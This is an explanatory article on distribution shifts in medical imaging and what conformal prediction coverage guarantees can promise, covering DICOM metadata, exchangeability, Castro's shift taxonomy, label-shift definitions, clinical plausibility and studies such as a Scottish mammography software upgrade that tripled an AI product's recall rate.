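# Distribution shifts in medical imaging: which are clinically plausible, how they are described when metadata are missing, and what coverage guarantees can promise

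## How an image becomes a prediction set, and what the coverage guarantee assumes

Medical imaging models, today mostly neural networks, use an X-ray, a CT or MRI scan, a photograph of the skin or a digitised tissue slide to assign a probability to each possible diagnosis. Developers fit these models to images labelled with a known diagnosis. Hospitals then run them on images from other scanners and patients, and the error rate that the developers measured may no longer hold. Statisticians call such a change in the data a distribution shift, meaning that the joint distribution of images and labels at deployment differs from the one on which the developers built or calibrated the model.

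Because any model makes mistakes, reporting a short list of diagnoses can be safer than reporting only one. Conformal prediction is a statistical method for choosing this list, called a prediction set, so that it contains the true diagnosis at a rate the user picks beforehand, say 90%. Much of the method's appeal in medicine comes from a mathematical proof that it achieves this rate. The proof relies on an assumption about how later images relate to the ones used for calibration, and a change of scanner is enough to violate that assumption.

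### From the patient to the model

When a doctor orders a chest CT scan for a 64-year-old woman with a cough, the model receives the scan as a file in the DICOM format (Digital Imaging and Communications in Medicine), the standard that hospital scanners and archives share. The file contains the pixels and a DICOM header, a set of structured fields for metadata, the recorded facts about an image other than its pixels. The standard requires some fields to be filled in, lets others be blank and makes the rest optional, so a file may hold much less metadata than the standard allows. In an ordinary CT file, the field for the patient's sex must be present but may be empty, and the field for the scanner's model name may be missing altogether.

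Before the scan, the scanner usually fetches the patient's details from the hospital's records. The header has fields for the patient's birth date, age, sex, height, weight and ethnic group, and for the name of the hospital. The diagnosis, which is the label that matters for the model, is normally in a separate radiology or pathology report.

The scanner then sends X-rays through her chest from many angles and measures how much comes out on the other side. The header can hold the scanner's manufacturer, model, serial number and software version. Much about the image also depends on the protocol, the preset list of settings that the radiographer picks for the clinical question. These settings include tube voltage and current, slice thickness, and whether the patient receives a contrast agent. The header has separate fields for most of them and a field for the protocol's name, which hospitals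 tend to make up themselves. An MRI header has fields for magnet strength and pulse timing instead.

A reconstruction program turns the scanner's measurements into cross-sectional images. The program's filter, or kernel, determines whether they look sharp and grainy or smooth and soft, so the same measurements can produce visibly different images of the same lung nodule. The scanner then writes the file and sends it to the hospital's archive. The file's header can record the kernel, usually under the manufacturer's own name for it, as well as the pixel size, the image's dimensions, the number of bits per pixel and whether the image has been compressed with loss of detail.

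The software around the model then crops the scan, resizes it and rescales its brightness before passing it to the network. The original header does not record these steps. For a tissue slide, cutting, staining and slide scanning take the place of protocol and reconstruction. At nearly every step, something can change the pixels without any change in the patient's disease.

### Split conformal prediction, step by step

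Suppose the network returns four probabilities for the woman's nodule: 0.56 for primary lung cancer, 0.27 for a granuloma (a lump of inflamed tissue, often from an old infection), 0.12 for a metastasis and 0.05 for a hamartoma (a benign growth). These probabilities may not match real frequencies. For example, diagnoses given a probability of 0.56 could be correct only a third of the time.

Split conformal prediction corrects for this with a modest number of labelled cases. It is the most widely used version of conformal prediction, and Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024), in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, trace it to work by Papadopoulos and colleagues in 2002. The procedure is short:

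1. Hold out n labelled cases that played no part in training the model. These are the calibration cases.
2. Compute a nonconformity score for each one. This is a number for how badly a label fits an image according to the model. A simple choice, which Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, use as their first example, is one minus the probability that the model gave to the true diagnosis.
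3. Sort the n scores from smallest to largest and take the r-th, where r = ⌈(n+1)(1−α)⌉. Here α is the error rate the user will tolerate, and the brackets mean rounding up to a whole number. This score is the threshold.
4. For a new image, compute the score of every candidate label and report each label that scores no higher than the threshold.

With n = 99 and α = 0.1, the formula gives r = 100 × 0.9 = 90, so the threshold is the 90th smallest of the 99 scores. Suppose it is 0.80. The four candidate diagnoses for the woman's nodule score 0.44, 0.73, 0.88 and 0.95. Only the first two are below the threshold, so the prediction set is {primary lung cancer, granuloma}.

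The proof depends on the n+1 in the formula. With 50 calibration cases, a plain 90% cutoff would be the 45th score, which could give coverage of only 45/51, or 88%. The formula uses the 46th score, and 46/51 is just over 90%. With fewer than nine cases and α = 0.1, r exceeds n, so no score can serve as the threshold and the method must include every label in the prediction set.

### What the guarantee states

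Coverage is the probability that the prediction set contains the true label. Write X for the new image, Y for its true diagnosis and C(X) for the set. The guarantee is

P(Y ∈ C(X)) ≥ 1 − α,

and, if no two scores tie, the probability is exactly r/(n+1). In the example it is 90/100.

The guarantee follows from ranking the new patient's score for her true diagnosis together with the 99 calibration scores, from lowest to highest. If the new case is of the same kind as the calibration cases, its score is equally likely to hold any rank from 1 to 100. The prediction set includes the true diagnosis when that score is no higher than the 90th calibration score, which means that its rank among all 100 is between 1 and 90. The probability of this is 90%.

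This argument doesn't depend on the quality of the model. A poor model also reaches 90% coverage, by producing sets that may be too large to be useful. In *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification*, Mehrtens, Bucher and Brinker (2025) show that 90% coverage can mean little when there are only two labels, such as benign and malignant. A method can reach it with 80% correct single-label sets, 10% wrong single-label sets and 10% sets containing both labels. It can also reach it with 90% sets containing both labels and 10% single-label sets that are all wrong.

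The guaranteed coverage is an average over both new patients and possible sets of 99 calibration cases, as though the hospital collected a fresh calibration sample for each new patient. Kladny, Schölkopf and colleagues (2025) object in *A Critical Perspective on Finite Sample Conformal Prediction Theory in Medical Applications* that a clinic calibrates once, or rarely, and then keeps the same threshold for many patients, so its actual coverage depends on which calibration sample it drew.

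The 90% guarantee also does not apply to any particular set. A radiologist who sees a set with a single diagnosis cannot conclude that it has a 90% chance of being right, because the guarantee does not apply separately to one-label sets. Mehrtens and colleagues criticise published work that kept only these sets to raise accuracy. They argue that one-label sets are often more accurate, but that this comes from the network's own confidence and conformal prediction gives no control over it.

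### Ninety percent of whom?

The guarantee concerns marginal coverage, the coverage averaged over every patient, site and diagnosis in the mix that supplied the calibration cases. Coverage within a patient group is the same probability among members of that group only, for instance women over 70. Coverage within a site is the probability among images from one hospital, clinic or laboratory. Marginal coverage is the average of the group coverages, each weighted by the group's share of the patients, and an average can hide a good deal:

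| | Patients | True diagnosis in the set | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority group | 800 | 760 | 95% |
| Minority group | 200 | 140 | 70% |
| Everyone | 1,000 | 900 | 90% |

The cause is the single threshold. If the model is less confident on minority patients, more of their true diagnoses score above 0.80 and drop out of the set, while higher coverage in the majority offsets the loss. The same problem can arise when a large teaching hospital and a small clinic pool their calibration cases. Mehrtens and colleagues give a dermatology example with a 5% minority, in which coverage is 92% for white patients and 62% for black patients. With 90% coverage overall, a group that makes up a fifth of patients could in principle have coverage as low as 50%, and one that makes up a tenth could have none. Angelopoulos and Bates use the second case to explain the problem.

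Coverage can be as uneven across diagnoses as across patients. Changing the score can partly correct this. According to Angelopoulos and Bates, the one-minus-probability score yields the smallest sets on average but tends to cover hard subgroups too rarely and easy ones too often. Their alternative ranks the labels from most to least probable and adds up the probabilities down to the label in question. The granuloma in the example would score 0.56 + 0.27 = 0.83, which the hospital would compare with a threshold computed from scores of the same type. Coverage can still be uneven with this cumulative score. Mehrtens and colleagues used it on a public collection of skin images with seven diagnoses, drawing calibration samples of 500 images from the same collection as the test images. Overall coverage met its target, but coverage was above the target for ordinary moles, the most frequent class,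 and below it for every other diagnosis, including melanoma.

A firmer remedy is to calibrate each group separately, with its own threshold. If 20 of the 99 calibration cases come from the minority group, its threshold is the 19th smallest of those 20 scores, since 21 × 0.9 rounds up to 19. The guarantee then holds within each group. Separate thresholds for each diagnosis also work, even though the diagnosis is unknown at the time of the scan, because the method compares each candidate label with that label's own threshold. But group thresholds require knowing which group a new patient belongs to, which often depends on whether the right header field is filled in. They also require a lot of data. Mehrtens and colleagues note that a hospital would need a calibration set for every combination of attributes and diagnosis, and that it will not find enough cases of rare conditions.

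*The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (2019) reviews proofs that no method can guarantee 90% coverage for every individual image without assumptions about the distribution. Angelopoulos and colleagues explain that, for inputs that vary continuously, any method with such a guarantee would have to include each label, right or wrong, with probability of at least 90% at every possible input. The calibration data almost never contain the exact input in question, so they cannot rule out that an unusual diagnosis belongs to that input. Guaranteeing coverage for each group or site is a workable compromise because groups and sites recur.

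### Exchangeability, and why a new scanner breaks it

The proof relies on the new score being equally likely to hold any rank, which follows if the calibration cases and the new case are exchangeable. Cases are exchangeable if shuffling them into any order leaves their joint distribution the same. Independent draws from one population satisfy this, and so do cases picked at random from one archive. The training images need not be exchangeable with these cases. A hospital can buy a model trained on another continent and still get 90% coverage, provided that it calibrates on its own cases and that those are exchangeable with its future patients. It cannot calibrate on the training images, because the model was fitted to them and their scores are too low as a result.

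Medical data often violate the exchangeability assumption without anyone noticing. If 99 calibration images are 33 slices from each of three patients, slices from the same patient resemble one another more than they resemble a slice from a fourth patient. *Distribution-free inference with hierarchical data* (Lee, Barber and Willett, 2023) addresses the same problem for pupils in classrooms, and its solution also applies to sites. It assumes hierarchical exchangeability instead, meaning that whole groups are exchangeable and so are the members within each group. Each calibration group gets the same total weight, however many cases it contributed, and a hypothetical score of infinity gets the same weight as one group. The threshold is the smallest score at which the cumulative weight reaches 90%. This gives at least 90% coverage for a case from a new group, on average over groups. When the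 groups are hospitals, the method needs at least nine calibration sites to be useful. With eight, the real scores carry only 8/9 of the weight, or 89%, so the threshold is infinite and the prediction set includes every label. The guarantee also requires the new site to be exchangeable with the calibration sites.

A scanner acquired after calibration violates this assumption. Suppose all 99 calibration cases came from scanner A, which the hospital then replaces with scanner B. Only the 100th case now comes from B, so shuffling the sequence changes its distribution. If B's smoother images lower the probability that the model gives to the true diagnosis, the new scores will tend to rank high among the calibration scores. If 25% of patients on scanner B have a true-label score above the threshold of 0.80, coverage for patients on that scanner is 75%. The documented coverage is still 90%, and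 the output shows no sign of the drop. Coverage did fall short when Mehrtens and colleagues applied a tumour classifier to images from hospitals absent from its calibration data.

A new scanner does not necessarily lower coverage. If B's images are clearer, coverage can rise, making the prediction sets larger than necessary. The proof uses only the scores, so the guarantee still holds if the new scanner doesn't change their distribution. It can also hold when a hospital uses two scanners. If both were in use while the hospital collected its calibration cases at random, and each continues to handle the same share of cases, the cases are exchangeable. The 90% guarantee then holds on average across the two scanners, though perhaps not for each one.

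A change in the patient mix can break exchangeability even when the equipment stays the same. Angelopoulos and Bates describe a model for MRI scans whose calibration cases are half infants and half adults, while in practice 95% of patients are adults. If the prediction sets cover 97% of adults and 83% of infants, overall coverage is the promised 90% on the calibration cases but about 96% in practice. In a children's hospital where 95% of patients are infants, it would be about 84%.

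## The kinds of shift, and what makes one clinically plausible

A new scanner and a different mix of adults and infants can both break exchangeability, but they affect different steps in the process from patient to label and need different remedies. Castro, Walker and Glocker (2019), in *Causality matters in medical imaging*, classify shifts by where the change occurs, and several later papers on medical images use their terms. The classification helps with guarantees because each kind of shift leaves part of the process unchanged, and a correction or a proof can rely on that part.

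### Five points where something can change

The scheme keeps X for the image and Y for the label, though the label no longer has to be a diagnosis. It adds Z, the patient's true anatomy. Nobody observes Z directly, and the image is an imperfect measurement of it. For the woman with the cough, Z is her lung with the nodule in it.

How the three relate depends on where the label comes from. Castro and colleagues ask whether editing the image beforehand could have changed the label. Retouching a scan would not change a biopsy result. The disease causes the image, so the model has to infer the cause from its effect, which they call an anticausal task. A radiologist who outlines a brain tumour on an MRI scan would draw a different outline if the image had been retouched, so the image causes the label and the task is causal. The same photograph of a mole can be used for either kind of task, depending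 on whether the label is the biopsy result or the dermatologist's impression that the mole looks suspicious.

In an anticausal task, the joint probability of label, anatomy and image is

P(Y) · P(Z∣Y) · P(X∣Z),

which stands for how common each diagnosis is, how it shows in the body, and how the equipment turns the body into an image. In a causal task it is

P(Z) · P(X∣Z) · P(Y∣X),

which stands for who comes to be scanned, how the equipment images them, and how annotators label what they see. Any factor can change while the others stay the same. P(X∣Z) appears in both products, which leaves five kinds of shift:

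| Shift | Factor that changes | Task | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Population | P(Z) | Causal | The hospital starts to see older patients |
| Acquisition | P(X∣Z) | Either | A new scanner produces smoother images |
| Prevalence | P(Y) | Anticausal | Pneumonia becomes more common |
| Manifestation | P(Z∣Y) | Anticausal | Screening finds cancers while they are still small |
| Annotation | P(Y∣X) | Causal | Trainees take over labelling from senior radiologists |

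Some of these shifts are much easier to correct than others. Castro and colleagues argue that a population shift in a causal task needs no correction in principle, since the same image still gets the same label, provided the model fits well and its training data cover the new kind of patient. For a prevalence shift, developers can reweight cases by the ratio of each diagnosis's new frequency to its old one. For an acquisition shift, they usually resample the images to a common resolution and rescale their intensities. Manifestation shift cannot be corrected without strong assumptions about how the disease's appearance has changed, and annotation shift may require experts to relabel cases.

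Researchers often use the term population shift for any change in patients' age, sex or ancestry, whatever the source of the labels. In an anticausal task, such a change affects both P(Y) and P(Z∣Y), because older patients have different diseases and the same disease can look different in them. *Diagnosing failures of fairness transfer across distribution shift in real-world medical settings* (Schrouff, Harris and colleagues, 2022) accounts for this by adding age and sex to the scheme as causes of both the diagnosis and the image.

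It isn't always clear which kind of task a dataset represents. *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI* (Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues, 2024) studies pneumonia using two public collections of chest X-rays. For one, radiologists reread the images and marked opacities that resembled pneumonia, which makes the task causal. For the other, the labels come from radiology reports, and Castro and colleagues point out that a radiologist may base a report partly on blood tests. Two models that both detect pneumonia could therefore be subject to different kinds of shift, and the records needed to determine which kind applies may no longer exist.

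### Two definitions of label shift

Machine learning already had names for most of these shifts. Castro and colleagues say that population shift roughly corresponds to covariate shift, prevalence shift to target shift (also called label shift), acquisition shift to domain shift, manifestation shift to conditional shift, and annotation shift to concept shift. Covariate shift and label shift matter most for coverage guarantees. Under covariate shift, P(X) changes while P(Y∣X), the probability of each label given the image, stays the same. Under label shift, P(Y) changes while P(X∣Y), the appearance of each diagnosis, stays the same.

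*Causal Transfer in Medical Image Analysis* (Abdelsamea, Anyimadu and colleagues, 2026) and *Bias Assessment and Data Drift Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (Dombrowski, Prenner and Kainz, 2024) both define label shift in this way. Roschewitz and colleagues instead write that P(Y∣X) stays the same. The two definitions lead to different answers when a doctor asks how likely a patient with a positive result is to have the disease.

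Suppose a model flags chest X-rays for pneumonia with a sensitivity of 80%, meaning that it flags 80% of the patients who have it, and a specificity of 90%, meaning that it clears 90% of those who don't. In summer 10% of the patients have pneumonia, and in winter 30% do. If pneumonia looks the same all year, the sensitivity and specificity stay as they were:

| Per 1,000 patients | Summer, prevalence 10% | Winter, prevalence 30% |
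|---|---|---|
| Patients with pneumonia | 100 | 300 |
| Correctly flagged | 80 | 240 |
| Wrongly flagged | 90 | 70 |
| Share of flagged patients with pneumonia | 80/170 = 47% | 240/310 = 77% |

The last row is the positive predictive value, which is P(Y∣X) for a positive result. It rises from 47% to 77%, so a hospital that still quotes 47% in winter is wrong. Under the usual definition of label shift, P(Y∣X) has to change. A negative result also becomes less reassuring, because the share of patients who test negative but have pneumonia rises from 2.4% to 8.7% of all negative results.

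If P(Y∣X) stayed the same, the pneumonia rates of 47% among flagged patients and 2.4% among unflagged patients would hold all year. Prevalence could then reach 30% in winter only if the model flagged 62% of patients, instead of the 31% in the table. Specificity would fall to 53%, so healthy patients' X-rays would have to look far more like pneumonia than they did in summer, which is a different change from a rise in the number of cases.

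The definitions agree only when the image fully determines the label. Breast density, one of the tasks that Roschewitz and colleagues use, comes close. Radiologists assign the density category from the mammogram, so an image gets much the same category however common dense breasts are. The experiments by Roschewitz and colleagues also fit the usual definition, because they simulate a prevalence shift by selecting test cases according to the label, which does not change how each diagnosis looks.

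If a hospital knows that only the prevalence has changed, it can update well-calibrated probabilities by multiplying each diagnosis's probability by the ratio of its new to old prevalence, then rescaling the results to add up to 1. For a flagged patient, the multiplication gives 0.47 × 3 = 1.41 for pneumonia and 0.53 × 0.78 = 0.41 for no pneumonia. Rescaling gives a pneumonia probability of 1.41/(1.41 + 0.41) = 77%, as in the table.

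The same update does harm if something other than prevalence has changed. Suppose prevalence stays at 10%, but a new scanner makes the model wrongly flag 230 patients per 1,000 instead of 90. The share of flagged patients rises from 17% to 31%, as it did in winter. A hospital that mistakes this for a rise in prevalence will give flagged patients a 77% chance of pneumonia, when the true figure is 26% (80/310). Roschewitz and colleagues warn that correcting for label shift can drastically worsen calibration when the cause is a covariate shift.

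A new scanner may not cause a covariate shift, which requires P(Y∣X) to stay the same, although Roschewitz and colleagues and Dombrowski and colleagues both say that it does. Take 100 malignant and 100 benign lung nodules. On a sharp reconstruction, 80 of the malignant ones and 10 of the benign ones have spiky edges, so the chance that a smooth-looking nodule is cancer is 20/110, or 18%. A softer reconstruction makes half of the spiky nodules look smooth. Now 60 malignant and 95 benign nodules look smooth, so the chance is 60/155, or 39%, and P(Y∣X) has changed. If the new images are so distinctive that none of them could have come from the old scanner, P(Y∣X) is formally unchanged, but only because no image occurs on both scanners. The old cases then provide no information about the new ones without some further assumption. A guarantee for covariate shift therefore doesn't automatically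 extend to a new scanner.

Schrouff and colleagues use the names even more broadly, and their label shift includes changes in annotation as well as prevalence. Because usage is this loose, checking which probability an author holds fixed is safer than relying on the name.

### What makes a shift clinically plausible

Many shifts that fit these formulas will never happen in a hospital. Schrouff and colleagues write of "clinically plausible shifts", a phrase for which the field seems to have no agreed test. A workable definition has three conditions, all of which a hospital can check:

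1. A real event causes the shift. Someone can name the event, such as a scanner purchase, and say when it happened or how it could happen.
2. The images stay fit for diagnosis. They show the body part and view that the model is meant to read, and a radiologist would report on them without asking for a repeat.
3. The description of the shift lets changes occur together if they do so in practice. If one event brings both a new scanner and new patients, the description includes both.

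The first condition excludes adversarial noise, tiny pixel changes that someone computes to make a particular model fail. A radiologist would not notice them, so the images are still fit for diagnosis. No scanner or clinic produces these changes, but an attacker could, so they are a problem for computer security.

Arbitrary corruption is harder to exclude, because testers tend to pick changes that resemble real ones, such as brightening the image or adding noise. Stammel, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Stress Testing for Image Classification Models*, argue that simple changes of brightness or contrast do not capture clinically realistic variation and can make a model look more robust than it is. But *Domain Generalization with Quantum Enhancement for Medical Image Classification* (2026) links brightness to exposure, contrast to reconstruction, and noise to a low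 dose or ageing hardware. A brightness change can therefore meet the first condition, but only if some exposure setting in a real imaging service would produce a change of the same form and size.

Wrong inputs are individual images that the model was never meant to read, such as a knee X-ray sent to a chest model. Dombrowski and colleagues separate such outliers from drift, their term for a distribution shift over time. A hospital may have to retrain or withdraw the model after drift, whereas it sets a single outlier aside and keeps the model running. A misconfigured archive might send every side view of the chest to a model built for frontal views. This would be a real and repeated event, but the images are of the wrong kind, so they fail the second condition.

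A shift toward poorer image quality may or may not be clinically plausible. *Distribution shift detection for the postmarket surveillance of medical AI algorithms* simulated shifts from reference images of adequate, good or excellent quality. One shift left only the adequate images, which could easily happen at a busy clinic. Another consisted entirely of images of insufficient quality, a class absent from the reference data. This second shift is not plausible, though it could still do harm. The right response to an unusable image is to repeat the scan, whatever the model's coverage on it.

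Differences between research datasets often fail the first condition. *Multi-site validation of an interpretable model to analyze breast masses* goes through all five of Castro's shifts for one model at three sites. The malignant share of test cases was 36 of 78 (46%) at Duke University, 27 of 103 (26%) at Emory University, and 447 of 449 (99.6%) in a dataset from the company iCAD. Different referral practices could explain the gap between Duke and Emory. A clinic that investigates breast masses would not find cancer in 99.6% of them, so the iCAD figure presumably reflects how the cases were selected.

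Castro and colleagues treat selection as a separate process whose effects resemble those of other shifts. Choosing cases by diagnosis acts like a prevalence shift, and discarding noisy scans acts like an acquisition shift. Selecting by both image and diagnosis can create associations between the two that are absent from the wider patient population. A shift toward selected cases is implausible in a working clinic, but a shift from selected training data to unselected patients is quite plausible. For example, a developer who trains on equal numbers of cancers and benign masses, or only on clean images, builds in a shift that is present from the first day of clinical use.

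### Changes that arrive together

The third condition matters because real events usually change several factors at once. Schrouff and colleagues trained a model on 12,024 cases from a teledermatology service at 17 sites in the United States and applied it to 1,843 cases from Colombia. To find out what had changed, they tested each factor in turn, weighting the cases to cancel out differences in that factor's causes.

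The patients, the labels and the images all shifted between the United States and Colombia. The Colombian patients were older, with a median age of 44 against 40, though the sex ratio was similar. After weighting for age and sex, three of the 27 categories of skin condition still differed in frequency. After weighting for diagnosis as well, the images still differed, perhaps partly because people took different numbers of photographs. Among women over 65 with seborrhoeic keratosis, a harmless growth, the median was three photographs per case in the United States and five in Colombia, although this comparison rests on only 61 and 18 cases.

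Many common benchmarks combine several shifts at once. *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* (2025) pairs CheXpert with MIMIC-CXR, two large American collections of chest X-rays that differ in scanners, prevalence and population. The retinal photographs it uses differ in the same three ways. When a model loses accuracy between two such collections, we cannot attribute the loss to the scanners alone.

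Attempts to measure how much each kind of shift contributes to a change in performance run into the same difficulty. *Causal Attribution of Model Performance Gaps in Medical Imaging Under Distribution Shifts* (2025) concerns segmentation, the outlining of structures in an image. In an experiment designed to vary only the annotators, annotation contributed two to three times as much to the change in performance as acquisition did. Acquisition still contributed 1.6–5.8%, probably because different annotators had labelled different subsets of cases or because their habits had changed over time. In a second experiment, with different scanners, acquisition dominated.

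### Three hard cases

Suppose a hospital puts a CT scanner in a lorry and drives it to rural towns to screen smokers without symptoms for lung cancer. The scanner is new, the patients differ from those at the hospital, fewer of them have cancer, and the cancers are smaller. This shift is plausible if its description includes all these changes together. Schrouff and colleagues give a similar example, in which a new device becomes more available to groups who tend to be healthier or sicker.

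Testing each shift separately could miss a failure that occurs only when shifts combine. A model may cope with large nodules in soft images and small nodules in sharp ones, but do badly on small nodules in soft images. Allowing every combination would also be a mistake, because some do not occur in practice. Intensive-care patients, for example, will not be scanned in a mobile scanning lorry, and a guarantee that has to cover that case may need larger prediction sets for no benefit.

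A hospital whose model was calibrated on adults receives a scan of a nine-year-old. If this happens only once, the case is an outlier, and the hospital can choose not to run the model. If the hospital takes over a children's clinic, it faces a lasting population shift, and probably an acquisition shift too, since radiographers use lower doses for children. The shift is clinically plausible because a real event causes it and the scans are fit for diagnosis.

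No adult data can prepare the model for the shift to children. Castro and colleagues note that there is no guarantee for kinds of variation missing from the training data, and the same problem affects calibration. A hospital could reasonably exclude children from its coverage claim, but it needs a reliable record of each patient's age to enforce the exclusion.

A professional society may change its reporting guideline by lowering the size at which radiologists should call a nodule suspicious. The scanner, patients and images stay the same. If the label comes from the radiologist's report, this is a plausible annotation shift. If the label is a biopsy result, the guideline doesn't change the diagnosis but may change which patients have a biopsy, and therefore which cases the hospital can use for calibration.

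A monitor that examines only the images cannot detect the change in labelling, but the number of changed labels limits how far coverage can fall. Suppose the prediction sets covered 900 of 1,000 patients before the change, and the guideline changes 60 of the 1,000 labels. Coverage for the other 940 patients stays the same, so overall coverage must lie between 84% and 96%. Re-reading a sample of old cases under the new guideline would show how many labels change.

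Sometimes the labels radiologists use and the diseases patients have change together. Dombrowski and colleagues mention patchy opacities on chest X-rays that radiologists might have labelled as bacterial pneumonia before 2020 and as COVID-19 pneumonia afterwards. They class this as concept shift, but the new disease also changed which patients came to hospital and what illnesses they had.

### The events that clinicians expect

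The closest thing to a catalogue of the real events that cause shift is a letter to the *New England Journal of Medicine*, *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2021). It sorts the causes into changes in technology, in population and setting, and in behaviour. Its checklist includes new acquisition devices, new software, different demographics, a new clinical setting, changes in disease incidence, seasons and new diagnostic terms. For each item, it suggests what a hospital's AI governance committee should monitor and what frontline clinicians should report. Radiology staff, for example, might report a new scanning protocol.

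The checklist covers clinical AI of all kinds, and many of its examples involve blood tests or billing codes, but others involve images. *Supplement to “The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence”* describes a hip-fracture model that depended on the scanner's model and brand and on the date of the X-ray order. It also describes a melanoma model misled by surgical skin markings, and dermatologists, family doctors and patients are likely to mark skin at different rates. The list is based on published cases and the authors' own judgement, and they say it is not meant to be exhaustive.

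Professional bodies name broadly similar causes. Brady, Allen and colleagues (2024), in *Developing, purchasing, implementing and monitoring AI tools in radiology*, write on behalf of five radiology societies in North America, Europe, Australia and New Zealand. They identify differences in populations, scanners and protocols as sources of bias, and they want hospitals to monitor a model's accuracy after it enters use. *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence*, a British article, adds diagnostic criteria and reporting standards. American and European regulators require manufacturers to monitor their devices after sale. But according to Chow, Lee and Wu (2025), in *How Do Radiologists Currently Monitor AI in Radiology*, published standards seldom address how a working radiology department should monitor a model.

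No survey appears to have asked clinicians which shifts they expect. Chow and colleagues interviewed 16 radiologists in the United States and Europe about how they monitor AI, but their topics did not include this question. They also cite a 2022 survey in which 58.4% of 185 respondents were not comparing the AI's accuracy with the radiologist's diagnosis. The events in the following table therefore come from the checklist and from how imaging departments work, and nobody has measured how often each occurs.

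| Event | Kind of shift | Would a record show it? |
|---|---|---|
| Scanner purchase | Acquisition; also population if the scanner serves new patients | Usually, in the DICOM header, unless the scanner's fields are empty |
| Software upgrade | Acquisition | Sometimes. The header may give the scanner's software version, but not that of the software that prepares images for the model |
| Protocol change | Acquisition | Often, in the fields for individual settings. The protocol's name may stay the same |
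| New referral route | Population and prevalence, often manifestation | In part. Age and sex may show it, but the reason for referral is usually in the hospital's ordering system |
| Season | Prevalence, and to some extent population | The header gives the date, but only reports or test results show how common a disease is |
| Ageing equipment | Acquisition, usually gradual | Rarely in the header. Service logs and routine test scans may show it |
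| New reporting guideline | Annotation, if labels come from reports | Not in the header. The department may have a note of the date |

Of the shifts listed, ageing equipment has the weakest support. The checklist omits it, and *Domain Generalization with Quantum Enhancement for Medical Image Classification* mentions it only as a reason for simulating noise, without measuring any scanner as it aged. It is still plausible, because X-ray tubes and detectors wear out. The wear is gradual, so there may be no date on which to split the data into before and after until an engineer replaces the worn part and the images change abruptly.

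A change in a header field also doesn't prove that the images have changed. A software upgrade may change only the version number, or it may introduce a new reconstruction method that affects every scan. Some of the radiologists whom Chow and colleagues interviewed said that demographic data were sometimes incomplete too, which limited their ability to check for bias.

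## What changes of scanner, hospital and patients have done to performance

When an image header shows a new version number, only results from real patients can show whether the images changed and whether the model now makes more mistakes on them. Researchers have compared the performance of models before and after equipment changes, between hospitals and between groups of patients. Their findings range from no measurable loss to a loss that left a model little better than guessing.

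Most of these studies report the AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the probability that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient with the disease than to a randomly chosen patient without it, so 1 means perfect ranking and 0.5 means guessing. The AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so it would not change if a new scanner raised every patient's score by the same amount. But a hospital that acts on every score above a fixed threshold would then act on more patients. Conformal prediction also compares scores with a fixed threshold, so a steady AUC is weak evidence that coverage has held.

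### A software upgrade in Scottish breast screening

This difference between ranking and threshold was large in a Scottish breast screening service. In *Impact of different mammography systems on artificial intelligence performance*, de Vries, Colosimo and colleagues (2023) ran Mia, a commercial AI product, on stored mammograms from 55,916 women who attended routine screening between April 2016 and March 2019. The results did not affect the women's care. Mia scores each examination from 0 to 1 and recommends recalling the woman for further tests if the score reaches a threshold. Its developers had trained and tested it on images from four manufacturers' machines, including an older model from the maker of the Scottish machines, but had not evaluated it on the model the Scottish service used.

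The researchers set some cases aside for recalibration and tested Mia on the other 45,444. At the preset threshold, Mia would have recalled 48.3% of these women, whereas the service had recalled 5.0% of all attendees. The threshold was wrong, but Mia still ranked the women well, with an AUC of 0.95 on the full dataset.

The company then computed a new threshold from a sample of the service's own cases, which included 200 confirmed cancers. With the new threshold, Mia's monthly recall rate jumped on four of the five machines, on a different date for each. According to the image headers, each machine's software had changed from version 1.7 to version 1.8 on that date, which probably caused the jump. Mia's monthly recall rate was between 8.3% and 13.2% with the old version and between 23.8% and 38.6% with the new one. The first human reader's rate changed little, from a range of 3.8–6.9% to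 2.5–7.9%.

De Vries and colleagues' study supports a firmer conclusion about the cause than most studies of acquisition shift do. The machines were all of the same make and model, and Mia itself did not change. A change in the patients could explain the jumps only if it had occurred at each machine on the date that machine was upgraded. The upgrade included several enhancements that may affect how images look, but the researchers did not establish which one was responsible.

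The company finally set one threshold for each software version, with these results in the test data:

| | Women recalled | Recall rate | Cancers flagged, of 303 | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mia, preset threshold | 21,929 | 48.3% | 298 | 52.1% |
| Mia, a threshold for each version | 5,896 | 13.0% | 277 | 87.6% |
| First human reader | 2,446 | 5.4% | 261 | 95.2% |

The new thresholds would have spared about 16,000 women a recall but missed 21 cancers that the preset threshold would have caught. Mia would also have recalled 47 of 138 women whose cancers were found only between screening rounds. But its recall rate was still above the 9% that British standards allow for a pair of human readers. Recalibration also required cancers from examinations after the upgrade, which the service had little time to find. Only 66 screen-detected cancers were available, and the company needed 35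 extra cases to make the second threshold stable.

These recall rates translate roughly into coverage. Suppose the service had built prediction sets that included the label "no cancer" whenever the score was below the company's first recalibrated threshold. Fewer than 1% of the women had cancer, so nearly all of those recalled were healthy. Before the upgrade, the sets would have contained the right answer for about 87–92% of healthy women, depending on the month. Afterwards, they would have contained it for about 61–76%.

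The study covers one product at one screening centre, with images that are now at least seven years old. It shows that a routine upgrade can triple a model's recall rate, but not how often this happens.

### Scanner changes in CT, MRI and X-ray

Some kinds of imaging may be more sensitive to the scanner than others. In *The Impact of Scanner Domain Shift on Deep Learning Performance*, Guo, Lu and colleagues (2024) split each of seven public datasets by scanner manufacturer. They trained one network on each manufacturer's images and tested it on new patients from both sides of the split, repeating the procedure ten times. When the manufacturer changed, the AUC fell on average by 0.097 for MRI, 0.067 for X-ray and 0.02 for CT. It fell in ten of the 13 comparisons for which they give figures.

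Guo and colleagues suggest that performance drops least on CT because its settings are more standardised. In MRI, the contrast between tissues depends on pulse timing and other settings that differ between manufacturers. The explanation is reasonable, but the average for MRI comes from only two datasets, which gave very different results.

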